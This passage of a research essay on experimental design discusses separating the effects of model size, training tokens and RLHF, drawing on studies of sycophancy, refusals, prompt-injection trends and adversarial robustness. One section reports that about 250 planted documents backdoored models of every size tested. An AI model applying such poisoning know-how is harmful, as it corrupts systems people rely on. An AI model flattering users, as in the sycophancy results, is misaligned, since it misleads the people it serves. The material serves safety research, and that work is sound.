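| Resisting Correction | Copy out a sentence that contains a mistake | Worse, then better in most models; worse again at the end in the largest |
| Modus Tollens | Accept a valid logical inference | Reversed several times at every size |

A model's parameter count stays the same throughout its run, so a decline in accuracy during the run must come from training. On the first three tasks, accuracy declined during training at every model size. On Pattern Match Suppression, it fell sharply at about 1 billion tokens in every model except the smallest, where it fell later. The other models differ 4,000-fold in parameter count, so this is a threshold in training tokens. Comparing finished models of different sizes could not have revealed it, because they had all trained on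 400 times that much text.

Sig Figs and Into the Unknown differ in that more training made only large models worse. Perhaps a model needs a certain number of parameters to develop these failures, or perhaps small models would also develop them if they trained on more than 400 billion tokens. The checkpoints can't show which is true, because training stopped at that budget for every model size.

### Size trends at the last checkpoint

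On four of the tasks, large models improved and then got worse while small models were still improving. On such a task, whether larger models score higher or lower than small ones can depend on when training stops. In an invented example, a small model scores 55% after 20 billion tokens and 60% after 400 billion, while a large model scores 75% and then 50%. The large model is 20 points ahead at the first checkpoint and 10 points behind at the last.

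Prompt Injection offers a way to test what determines the turning point. Across model families, finished models did best on it when they had used around 10²¹ training operations, and did worse with more. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the small Anthropic models kept improving because they hadn't reached the scale where the decline begins. If training compute determines that scale, the rule C ≈ 6ND predicts when each model should peak:

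| Parameters | Tokens at 10²¹ operations |
|---|---|
| 52 billion | 3 billion |
| 2.7 billion | 62 billion |
| 810 million | 207 billion |
| 197 million | 850 billion |

The 197-million-parameter model would need more than twice the text it was trained on. A sweep at 400 billion tokens would then suggest that only models above a few hundred million parameters become vulnerable, even though a smaller one would too with longer training. McKenzie and colleagues published the curves for every checkpoint, so anyone can compare the actual peaks with these predictions. If the peaks came at the same number of tokens for every model size, compute would be the wrong explanation.

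The accuracy of Google's PaLM models on Modus Tollens, a logical inference test, collapsed and then partly recovered as model size grew. The correct answer to every question is "Yes", so a slight shift in a model's preference for "Yes" or "No" can move its accuracy from one extreme to the other. Anthropic's models switched like this several times in a single training run. PaLM's fall and recovery could therefore depend partly on where each training run happened to stop.

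A trend across model sizes is more credible if it keeps the same direction over the last several checkpoints. Checking this requires no extra training if the developer has kept the checkpoints.

### Unfinished models

The main technical objection to all this is that a checkpoint from the middle of a run is not equivalent to a model trained to completion on that many tokens. The difference comes from the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Many developers lower it along a cosine schedule, in which the rate after t of T planned steps is

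η(t) = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πt/T)).

The planned length T affects the learning rate at every step (*Survey of Optimizers*, 2026). For Pythia, T is the length of the full run, and the minimum rate is a tenth of the maximum. Ignoring the brief warm-up at the start, the rate at 20 billion tokens is still 99% of its peak, whereas in a run planned for 20 billion tokens it would have fallen to 10% by then. Halfway through the full run, the rate is 55% of its peak.

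The loss is like a long valley with steep sides. A high learning rate moves the model quickly along the valley but also makes it bounce between the walls. Lowering the rate stops the bouncing, so the loss drops. A checkpoint saved before this drop makes the model look worse than it would if training had been planned to end at that point.

*EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with complete schedules on 20 and 40 billion tokens against checkpoints at the same token counts from a run planned for 160 billion. All the models, including the checkpoints, received the same fine-tuning on 100,000 examples before the maths tests. In the table, a maths problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts is correct.

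| Model | Average on standard language tests | Easiest maths problems solved | Next level solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, complete run | 46.4% | 17.9% | 15.1% |
| 20 billion tokens, checkpoint | 46.1% | 11.4% | 12.6% |
| 40 billion tokens, complete run | 49.4% | 18.0% | 14.9% |
| 40 billion tokens, checkpoint | 49.1% | 9.4% | 8.7% |

On the language tests, the checkpoints were only 0.3 to 0.4 points behind, while doubling the text added 3 points. The maths results are more worrying, because someone relying on the checkpoints could report that doubling the text made the model worse, when it made almost no difference in the complete runs. These are low scores from a few runs, so some of the difference may be chance.

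The objection is weakest for comparisons between models trained on the same number of tokens. At any step, every Pythia size has completed the same fraction of its learning-rate schedule, so the schedule distorts the comparison only if lowering the learning rate helps some sizes more than others.

The changing learning rate is a more serious problem when comparing one model at different token budgets, because the later checkpoints have had both more text and a lower learning rate. If Anthropic's learning rate was falling by the end of the run, that could have contributed to the largest model's late downturn on Resisting Correction. It can't plausibly explain the drop on Pattern Match Suppression, which came after just 0.25% of the training text.

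Comparisons at equal compute or equal loss usually pair a fully trained small model with a large one that is partway through training. At equal compute, this disadvantages the large model. At equal loss, the large model has processed more text than it would have needed to reach that loss with a complete training schedule. Training every model from scratch, as Du and colleagues did with their smaller models, avoids this problem but loses the savings that make checkpoints attractive.

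### Constant learning rates and short branches

Researchers can use less compute by keeping the learning rate constant for most of the run. When they want a finished model at some token budget, they copy the current checkpoint and lower the rate as they train the copy further, while the main run continues unchanged. Developers call this schedule warmup-stable-decay.

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way. The team made branches that finished at 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens, and lowered the learning rate over roughly the last 210 billion tokens of each. The main run and its branches processed about 6.7 trillion tokens in total, while three separate runs would have required 12.6 trillion. Benchmark scores rose quickly in every branch once the learning rate began to fall, so testing only the main run would have underestimated the model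 at all three budgets.

In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024), Hägele and colleagues give the best evidence that such branches can replace complete runs. Their 1-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 billion tokens, had an average benchmark score of 46.26 with a cosine schedule and 46.23 with a learning rate held constant until the last 20% of the run, then lowered. They also trained models with 33 to 360 million parameters for 10, 20 and 30 tokens per parameter. Branches from a single run per size reached almost the same losses as separate cosine runs, with half the compute. They estimate that this method would have cut the compute for the Chinchilla study from 5.6 × 10²³ operations to 2.4 × 10²³. The evidence for larger models is more limited, since their only test at 8 billion parameters used 12 billion tokens.

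The evidence on how long each branch should be is mixed. Hägele and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off when the branch took up about 20% of training, and that 5% was nearly enough in a long run. In the proxy experiments for LLM-jp-4, longer branches kept helping across the range tested. *IMU-1* (2026), a report on a small language model, gives a training loss of 3.125 for both a cosine schedule and a 20% branch, but 3.234 for a 10% branch and 3.172 for a 30% branch. The 10% branch did worse than not lowering the learning rate at all (3.188), which is odd enough to suggest noise. Until the evidence is clearer, a study that compares sizes should use the same rule for branch length at every size.

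Two other choices can reintroduce the confounding. *Survey of Optimizers* notes that the best peak learning rate may depend on the total token budget, so a rate tuned for a main run of 6 trillion tokens may be slightly wrong for a branch that ends at 2 trillion. Some developers also change the data mixture while the learning rate is falling. Their branches then differ from the main run in data as well as learning rate, so a comparison of token budgets needs the same mixture throughout.

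For existing cosine runs such as Pythia, averaging the weights of several nearby checkpoints is a partial fix because it smooths out the bouncing. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging weights from the middle of a cosine run gave losses that largely matched those of shorter, complete runs. But the best averages covered 2,500 steps or fewer, and a window of that length contains only two or three of Pythia's saved checkpoints.

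All these tests measured loss or performance on ordinary benchmarks, not refusals, bias or deception. Hägele and colleagues found that scores on some ordinary benchmarks did not improve when the learning rate fell. A safety researcher could check whether lowering the rate affects a safety test by making one branch per model size and running the test before and after the rate is lowered. If the results barely change, the checkpoints from the main run, which need no extra training, are probably good enough.

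### Sycophancy after each stage

Developers can also save a checkpoint at the end of each training stage to help separate the effects of pretraining and preference training. Ganguli and colleagues took their snapshots within a single stage, RLHF. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used end-of-stage checkpoints in *Don't Blame The Preferences* to find out where sycophancy comes from. Many researchers blame preference training, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

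The study ran three sycophancy tests on three open models: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). SycEval measures how often a model gives up a correct maths or medical answer when the user objects. A test by Perez and colleagues measures how often the model sides with an opinion the user has expressed. ELEPHANT measures flattering or evasive responses to people seeking advice. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

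| Test | Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
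| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, three of them in OLMo 3. The average change was +4.2 points in those four and +0.3 points across all nine. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is mostly established by the end of supervised fine-tuning, and that preference training plays a secondary role.

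They support this by noting that the score after supervised fine-tuning was always at least 92% of the score after preference training. This ratio sometimes understates the effect of preference training, because a model that ignored the user's opinion would still score about 50% on the Perez test. Tülu 3's score rose from 72.1% for the base model to 84.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 92.0% after preference training, so preference training accounts for more than a third of the total rise.

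The largest late increase was in OLMo 3, whose Perez score rose by 11.7 points during its last training stage, reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check. Researchers who compared only the fine-tuned and final models could easily have attributed that rise to training on human preferences.

Even end-of-stage checkpoints can miss reversals. SmolLM3's SycEval score fell from 65.9% after pretraining to 24.5% after an extra training stage, then rose to 53.4% after supervised fine-tuning. The table shows only the first and last of these scores, which makes the change look like a single decline.

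Supervised fine-tuning also used about 7 times as many examples as preference training for Tülu 3, 17 times as many for OLMo 3 and 43 times as many for SmolLM3, which may partly explain its larger effect. Yang and colleagues also found that, in all three families, the preferred answers in the preference data activated an internal pattern linked to sycophancy more than the rejected answers did, so a longer round of preference training might have raised sycophancy further.

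Comparisons with the base models are less reliable than comparisons between later stages. On ELEPHANT, for example, the base models got a plain question-and-answer prompt, while the later checkpoints got a chat format. The base models also produced more incoherent answers, which the researchers filtered out. Some of the change after supervised fine-tuning could come from the different prompts and the filtering.

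The study includes only one model size per family, so it can't show whether preference training affects larger models differently. Comparing the three families wouldn't help, because they differ in training data and methods as well as size. Finding out would require checkpoints from the end of each training stage for several model sizes trained with the same recipe.

The results may not carry over to classic RLHF either. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate preference model, and SmolLM3 used a related method. In RLHF, the model writes new answers during training and can learn to flatter because flattery scores well, even if the original pairs contain little of it. Much of the supervised data also came from other companies' models already trained on preferences, so human preferences could have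 contributed to the sycophancy that appeared during supervised fine-tuning.

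## How can an experiment vary size, tokens and RLHF independently?

A researcher can separate size, tokens and RLHF by training every model size on every token budget, then giving each model every length of RLHF. Statisticians call this a factorial design. It includes combinations that may be missing from saved checkpoints, which only cover the runs a developer chose to make. The invented table of eight models was a small factorial design, with two values of each variable. Three values are better, because with only two sizes a steady rise looks the same as a sudden jump.

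### A nine-model grid and its price

An experiment could train models of three sizes (1, 3 and 10 billion parameters) on each of three token counts (20, 60 and 200 billion). The table gives the pretraining compute of each model as a fraction of the largest run, which takes 1.2 × 10²² operations.

| Parameters (N) | 20 billion tokens | 60 billion tokens | 200 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
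| 3 billion | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 10 billion | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The fractions add up to 1.96, so the eight smaller models together cost slightly less than the largest one alone.

This spacing allows several comparisons. Models in the same column differ in size but have the same number of training tokens. Models on the diagonal from top left to bottom right all have 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. Models on the other diagonal use almost the same amount of compute, about a tenth of what the largest run uses. For an equal-loss comparison, the researcher would measure the loss of all nine models and interpolate.

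Decay branches reduce the compute needed for the grid. Training each model size once, to 200 billion tokens, takes 1.4 times the compute of the largest run. If the models trained on 20 and 60 billion tokens branch off from these runs for the last fifth of their token budgets, the branches add 0.11 times the largest run's compute, for a total of about 1.5 times.

Each of the nine models then gets one RLHF run of 1,000 steps, with the same prompts and the same preference model. Saving a snapshot every 250 steps gives 36 models to test. This stage needs little compute compared with pretraining. For a model with N parameters, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) count 10N operations per token of reinforcement learning in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*: 2N to generate the token, 2N to run a frozen copy of the starting model for the KL penalty, and 6N to update the weights.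 If each step uses 256 answers averaging 500 tokens each, including the prompt, a run processes 128 million tokens. The nine runs together take about 0.5% of the compute of the largest pretraining run, and scoring the answers with a 10-billion-parameter preference model adds about 0.2%.

Running time is less favourable. Shen and colleagues needed about 160 GPU-hours for 2,000 steps with a model of just 50 million parameters, and they warn that the same number of operations can take different amounts of time.

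### Reading the results

Suppose the refusal rates are as follows. The numbers are invented, and each cell gives the rate after 250 RLHF steps and then after 1,000.

| Parameters (N) | 20 billion tokens | 60 billion tokens | 200 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 11% → 35% | 16% → 35% | 21% → 35% |
| 3 billion | 15% → 40% | 20% → 45% | 25% → 50% |
| 10 billion | 19% → 45% | 24% → 55% | 29% → 65% |

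A main effect is a difference between averages. After 1,000 steps, the 1-billion-parameter models average 35% and the 10-billion-parameter models average 55%, so the main effect of size is 20 points. The main effect of tokens is 10 points, from 40% to 50%. Each estimate uses six models, and the same corner models are used in both, so a factorial design provides more information from the same number of runs than changing one variable at a time.

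The corner cells show how size and tokens interact. After 1,000 RLHF steps, extra training tokens add nothing for the smallest model and 20 points for the largest, so the interaction is 20 points. After 250 steps, they add 10 points at every size, so there is no interaction. The effect of RLHF steps on the interaction between size and tokens is a three-way interaction.

Main effects alone can hide how the effect of size depends on the token budget. The main effect of tokens is 10 points at both snapshots, which on its own suggests that the length of RLHF makes no difference to the effect of tokens. The main effect of size rises from 8 points to 20, but the 20 points after 1,000 steps is an average over token budgets, with 10 points at the smallest and 30 at the largest. A paper on a factorial experiment should therefore report the result for every combination of size, tokens and RLHF steps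 it tested.

### Why 36 snapshots are not 36 experiments

The four snapshots from one RLHF run share a pretrained model, so they also share any chance variation from its pretraining. Agricultural field trials have the same problem. Water is hard to confine, so researchers might irrigate whole fields and then try different fertilisers on strips within each field. They called this a split-plot design. The strips in a field share its soil, which makes fertilisers easier to compare. But the evidence about irrigation depends on the number of fields, however many strips each one has.

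Here the pretrained models are the fields and the snapshots are the strips. A measured refusal rate can be written as

y = (effects of size, tokens and steps) + w + e

where w is luck shared by all four snapshots and e is luck particular to one. Suppose w has a standard deviation of 4 points and e of 2. The average of four snapshots then has a variance of 16 + 4/4 = 17, or a standard deviation of 4.1 points. If a researcher treats the snapshots as independent, the calculation becomes (16 + 4)/4 = 5, or 2.2 points. The error bars on the size effect would be about half as wide as they should be.

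Because w cancels, the difference between two snapshots of one run has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, compared with 6.3 for the difference between two separately pretrained models at the same step. The experiment therefore measures the effect of RLHF steps more precisely than the effects of size and tokens.

Unlike strips of land, snapshots come in a fixed order, with step 250 always before step 500. Chance variation can build up during a run, so neighbouring snapshots tend to resemble each other. Repeating the RLHF from the same pretrained model would separate this variation from chance variation in pretraining, and by the estimate above it takes very little compute.

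Decay branches from the same pretraining run also share its early training. If a 3-billion-parameter run starts badly, the models at all three token budgets are affected. The lower-compute version of the grid therefore has only three independent pretraining runs, one per size. It is good for studying tokens and RLHF but weak for studying size, which is usually what the researcher wants to know about.

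### Random seeds

A random seed is the number that sets the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the text. With only one run for each combination of size, tokens and RLHF steps, researchers can't tell whether an unexpected result comes from the combination or from the seed.

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) provide the best public evidence on seeds in *PolyPythias*. They repeated the pretraining of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, until they had ten runs of each. Average accuracy on ordinary tests was mostly consistent between seeds. The two outliers were 410-million-parameter runs with sudden spikes in training loss, so a single run at that size would have had a one-in-five chance of being an outlier.

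Individual answers varied much more between seeds than averages did. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. By the end of training, it was about 0.5, which means that two models of the same size would give the same answer about 62% of the time on questions with four equally popular options. Measures of gender bias also varied widely between seeds. The researchers suspect that the tests are unreliable and doubt that the models differ so much in bias. Either way, a safety study that runs such a test on one model per size could easily report noise as a trend.

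Interactions need more seeds than main effects. With one seed per cell and the random variation assumed above, the 20-point interaction after 1,000 steps has a standard error of 8.9 points, so it is just over two standard errors from zero. With three seeds per cell, the standard error falls to 5.2 points.

Training the whole grid three times takes 5.9 times as much compute as the largest run. Repeating every model except the two that need the most compute takes only 0.66 times the largest run's compute per extra seed, but this assumes that results vary between seeds about as much for large models as for small ones. Both of van der Wal and colleagues' odd runs were in the largest size they trained, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

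### Setting learning rates

Using the same learning rate for every model can distort size comparisons. A rate that suits a 1-billion-parameter model may be too high for one with 10 billion, and the larger model's poorer training would then look like an effect of size. Shen and colleagues used a single peak rate for models from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, so their size comparisons carry this risk.

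The comparison is fairer if every model size gets the same amount of tuning. The researcher could try three learning rates for each size at 20 billion tokens and keep the one with the lowest held-out loss. The two extra rates would add 0.28 to the total compute. Choosing by refusal rate would be a mistake, because the researcher would be tuning the outcome the experiment is meant to measure.

Choosing how to tune the peak learning rate still involves a judgement. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested several peak rates and found that a moderate one gave the lowest pretraining loss, while higher ones produced models that lost less of their earlier ability when fine-tuned. Two sensible tuning rules can therefore produce models that respond differently to later training. Repeating a few of the small cells at half and double the chosen rate takes little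 compute and shows whether the effects change. The RLHF learning rate needs the same check, with KL divergence recorded at each snapshot.

### When leaving out cells loses the answer

A fractional factorial design trains only some of the combinations. The invented table of eight models shows the risk. Suppose a researcher trains these four:

| Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | RLHF steps | Refusals |
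|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 200 billion | 200 | 20% |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 200 | 15% |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1,000 | 30% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1,000 | 60% |

This selection overestimates the effect of tokens, even though each variable takes each of its values twice. The two models trained on more tokens average 40% and the other two 22.5%, so the estimated effect is 17.5 points, compared with 10 in the full table. The extra 7.5 points are half of the 15-point interaction between size and RLHF, which this selection confounds with the effect of tokens. The researcher can't detect the mistake or estimate the interaction from these four models.

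Fractional designs work well for screening many settings when interactions are small, but they suit this problem badly because the main question is whether the effect of size depends on tokens or RLHF. There is also no reason to skip any RLHF snapshots, since they take so little compute. The most tempting run to drop is the 10-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens, because dropping it would halve the compute needed for the grid.

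Qi and colleagues trained models with 1 and 4 billion parameters on various token budgets, running a complete learning-rate schedule for each budget. They then pretrained the models further on maths and applied supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The table shows each model's accuracy on maths problems, using its most common answer from 16 attempts.

| Parameters (N) | 80 billion tokens | 160 billion tokens |
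|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 21.4% | 22.5% |
| 4 billion | 20.0% | 34.8% |

Without the bottom-right cell, neither size nor tokens appears to matter, and adding their separate effects predicts 21.1% for the missing model. That model scored 34.8%. Almost all of the improvement comes from the interaction between size and tokens, which appears only in the model that takes the most compute to train.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also leaves out one combination of model size and training text. It compares a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens with a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the same text, and with a 1-billion-parameter model trained on an additional 10 billion maths-heavy tokens. The larger model started out better at maths but gained little more from reinforcement learning than the smaller one. The extra text substantially increased the gain, but because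 it differed in kind from the original text, the increase can't be attributed to the number of tokens alone. The paper has no 4-billion-parameter model trained on the extra text, so it can't show how model size and the extra text interact.

### Poisoned documents: the number or the share?

In a data poisoning attack, someone plants documents in the training text so that a model misbehaves when it sees a certain trigger. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the text. Larger models usually train on more text, so an attacker would have to plant more documents to keep the same share, and the attack would become less practical as models grow.

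Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested an attack whose trigger makes the model write gibberish. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They trained each of these eight combinations of size and tokens with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three seeds each time, for a total of 72 models.

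Whether the poisoning worked depended on the number of poisoned documents, and their share of the training tokens made little difference. A hundred poisoned documents didn't work, but 250 worked at every model size, even though they made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

From the smallest to the largest of the four main models, both parameters and clean text increase more than twentyfold. Larger models might learn from fewer examples while the extra clean text dilutes the poison, and these four models alone can't rule out that the two effects cancel. The runs with additional token budgets suggest otherwise. At a fixed size of 600 million or 2 billion parameters, a fourfold range of clean text made little difference, so there was little dilution for greater size to offset. Souly and colleagues used only one token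 budget for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, so the effects could still cancel there, though that would require a dilution effect that the smaller models don't show.

The choice of what to hold constant could have reversed the apparent finding. If poisoned documents had made up a fixed share of the text, the largest model would have received about 22 times as many of them as the smallest. In a size sweep, large models might then have seemed easier to poison only because they had received more of these documents.

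The attack's success depends mostly on the number of poisoned documents, but their timing also matters. In a separate experiment on a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, Souly and colleagues found that the attack needed more poisoned examples when they were packed more densely into each training batch. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour. Further training on clean text also gradually weakened the attack.

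### Size crossed with later training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) varied both model size and the amount of adversarial training in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They used ten Pythia models, whose original versions have 14 million to 12 billion parameters and were all pretrained on the same number of tokens. They turned the models into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam, then attacked them with programs that search for added text that causes misclassification. In each round of adversarial training, they attacked the model, trained it on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples, and saved a checkpoint.

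Before adversarial training, the effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

Adversarial training helped models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute to reach a given level of robustness, so they were more efficient per round and less efficient per unit of compute. Large models that started with an advantage kept it but didn't widen it, which suggests little interaction between size and rounds, at least on the log-odds scale in Howe and colleagues' plots. Size mattered more when they changed the attack slightly after training, because larger models kept more of their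 protection, though no model kept much when they changed the attack further.

The experiment pretrained every model on the same number of tokens, so it can't show whether longer pretraining would have had the same effect as more parameters. Researchers could vary the number of tokens without new pretraining by starting the adversarial training from earlier Pythia checkpoints.

Shen and colleagues come closest to the full three-way design, although they studied chess. They pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about moves, and then used reinforcement learning with a reward for solving a puzzle exactly. In their main analysis, they cover 36 combinations of size and pretraining, with models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, and follow each through 1,000 to 5,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

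Models with a lower pretraining loss did better after a given amount of reinforcement learning, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.99. Their rate of improvement was related mainly to the number of pretraining tokens. In a formula with both tokens and parameters, a tenfold increase in tokens raised the rate about twice as much as a tenfold increase in parameters.

The estimate for tokens is more reliable than the one for size. When Shen and colleagues refitted their formula four times, leaving out one model size each time, the coefficient for tokens stayed between 0.016 and 0.019, while the coefficient for size ranged from 0.004 to 0.014. Four sizes are evidently too few to estimate the size coefficient precisely.

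Shen and colleagues measure reinforcement learning in operations, and each token takes 34 times as many operations in a 680-million-parameter model as in a 20-million-parameter one. At equal compute, the larger model therefore trains on far fewer tokens. This affects any comparison of sizes at a fixed amount of compute, but not the improvement for each tenfold increase in compute. The experiment also used an exact reward for chess moves, whereas RLHF uses a learned model of human preferences, so the result is a reason to test RLHF in the same way but can't replace that test.

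### Does longer pretraining change what later training does?

If the token budget changes how a model responds to RLHF, then using the same number of RLHF steps for every model in an equal-token size sweep doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the small models have been trained on far more tokens relative to their size.

The best-known evidence is from Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pre-training, but after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token one, and about 2% worse on several standard tests. They did not see this in the 7-billion-parameter model at up to 3 trillion tokens. If we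 compared the two fine-tuned models at 3 trillion tokens, we would therefore attribute the whole gap to size, when part of it comes from overtraining the smaller model.

The OLMo checkpoints came from a single run, so later ones also had lower learning rates. To remove that confound, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. When they fine-tuned every model at the same learning rate, those with longer pretraining again lost more of their general ability. Tuning that rate for each model helped, but after fine-tuning on four of six tasks, the 30-million-parameter models with the longest pretraining were still worse at predicting ordinary web text.

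Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, replied that the falling learning rate causes much of the damage. They measured how much a model's predictions change when random noise is added to its weights. In two models whose developers held the learning rate constant and then lowered it, this sensitivity stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose sharply. In one of them, SmolLM3, the loss of ability from fine-tuning jumped at the same point. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) fits this explanation.

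Rofin and colleagues say that their evidence is correlational. It also doesn't fully explain why Springer and colleagues' small models became more fragile with longer training, since they all finished at a learning rate of zero. Training on more tokens may itself increase fragility, or longer runs may do more damage because they spend more steps at low learning rates. In the nine-model grid, every model should have the same kind of learning-rate decay before RLHF starts. Otherwise the measured effect of tokens would include the effect of stopping some models before their decay was complete.

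Springer and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning, and studies that did had differing results. Shen and colleagues' chess models improved faster during reinforcement learning when they had more pretraining. In Qi and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter models, the benefits of more pretraining levelled off after about 80 billion tokens, and some scores on tasks other than maths fell after 160 billion. The results may differ because Shen and colleagues pretrained only on chess text, while Qi and colleagues started with general web pages.

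### The last text before fine-tuning

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro measured refusals directly in *Similar Models Learn Differently* (July 2026). They made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had been trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different source, such as ordinary web pages, maths or discussions of unsafe requests. After identical supervised fine-tuning, all six scored within about a point of each other on refusals, ability and instruction following.

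The two copies diverged in the next stage of training. After direct preference optimisation for helpfulness, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32 points in the copy that had last trained on web pages and by 24 points in the copy that had last trained on safety text. After reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task, the rates fell by 17 and 6 points respectively, even though both copies learned the arithmetic equally well.

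The order of the text also mattered. When Lu and colleagues trained models on both safety text and web text, the average loss of refusals was 21 points if the safety text came last and 36 if it came first. However, the safety copy also refused more harmless requests.

Models matched before RLHF may therefore respond to it differently. The token budget is also hard to set, because the effect of safety text seems to depend on how much training came before it. The protection from 500 million tokens of safety text was 9.1 points when it followed 49 billion tokens, 3.0 after 504 billion and 0.5 after 4 trillion. The middle figure varied by 4.5 points between seeds, so it can't be distinguished from zero. Shrinking the safety text to 5 million tokens at the early checkpoint also removed nearly all the protection. The safety text's share of the training text seems to matter here, whereas the absolute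 number of documents mattered in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments taught a new behaviour, while this one changed how well an existing behaviour survived, so neither rule can be assumed to hold for a behaviour that hasn't been tested.

In the nine-model grid, the last 500 million tokens are 2.5% of the smallest budget and 0.25% of the largest. If the mixture of text changes towards the end of training, the short runs could respond much more strongly than the long ones, which is another reason to keep the mixture constant. Lu and colleagues used only one model size, so nobody knows whether the effect depends on size.

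### Are affordable grids too small to matter?

All these designs use models that are tiny by current standards. The largest run in the nine-model grid uses about a twenty-sixth of the compute of GPT-3, which dates from 2020. No model in the grid gets more than 200 tokens per parameter, while Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. An interaction found in small models could disappear at larger scale. Springer and colleagues, for example, found overtraining in a 1-billion-parameter model but not in a 7-billion-parameter one.

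A small grid can test the reasoning behind a claim about model size, though it can't measure an effect at frontier scale. If a behaviour first appears at 3 billion parameters with one token budget and at 10 billion with another, then parameter count alone doesn't determine the threshold. A claim that it does in larger models needs evidence from those models.

Researchers can also measure how badly their own grid extrapolates by fitting the smaller sizes and predicting the largest. When Shen and colleagues left out their largest models, which had 680 million parameters, their typical error was 0.048 on a scale where 1 means solving every puzzle. That is roughly three times the error of 0.013 to 0.017 they got when they left out one of the three smaller sizes, though the largest models were only 3.4 times the size of the next largest. They treat 0.048 as the minimum error for predictions about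 still larger models.

Compute is less of an obstacle than it seems. By the 6ND rule, training Souly and colleagues' 72 models took about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, mostly for the 13-billion-parameter runs. That is more than ten times what the nine-model grid requires. A group with that much compute could train the whole grid with several seeds and also train a few larger models in the conditions where the small ones had shown the strongest interaction. Held and colleagues' 255 models already vary size and tokens, so adding RLHF to them would take even less compute, though models that small may not show the behaviour of interest.

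That last limit is the hardest to overcome. If moral self-correction needs about 22 billion parameters, all nine models in the grid would score near zero and the experiment could not identify its cause. Researchers would have to start at that scale, where they might have the budget for only two sizes and two token counts, with several RLHF runs from each model.

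## What can regression recover from models that already exist?

Few safety researchers can afford to train a grid of models, but anyone can download models that others have trained. A regression on their test results can estimate the separate effects of size, tokens and RLHF, provided each varies enough independently of the others. Developers rarely choose training settings to make this possible.

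### The equation and its blind spots

Let y be a behaviour, such as the refusal rate, and let R be the amount of RLHF, measured for example by the square root of the KL divergence. A base model has R = 0. The regression is

y = a + b log N + d log D + r R + m (log N)(log D) + p (log N) R + q (log D) R + error

The coefficients b, d and r are the effects of size, tokens and RLHF, and m, p and q are their interactions. Because the equation includes interactions, b is the effect of size when log D and R are both zero, as in a model trained on a single token with no RLHF. Researchers therefore subtract the average from each variable before fitting the regression, so that b is the effect of size in a typical model.

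If every model trained on the same number of tokens, as Anthropic's seven models did, regression can't separate d from the constant or the interaction m from b. The slope for base models is b + m log D, which is the effect of size at that token budget.

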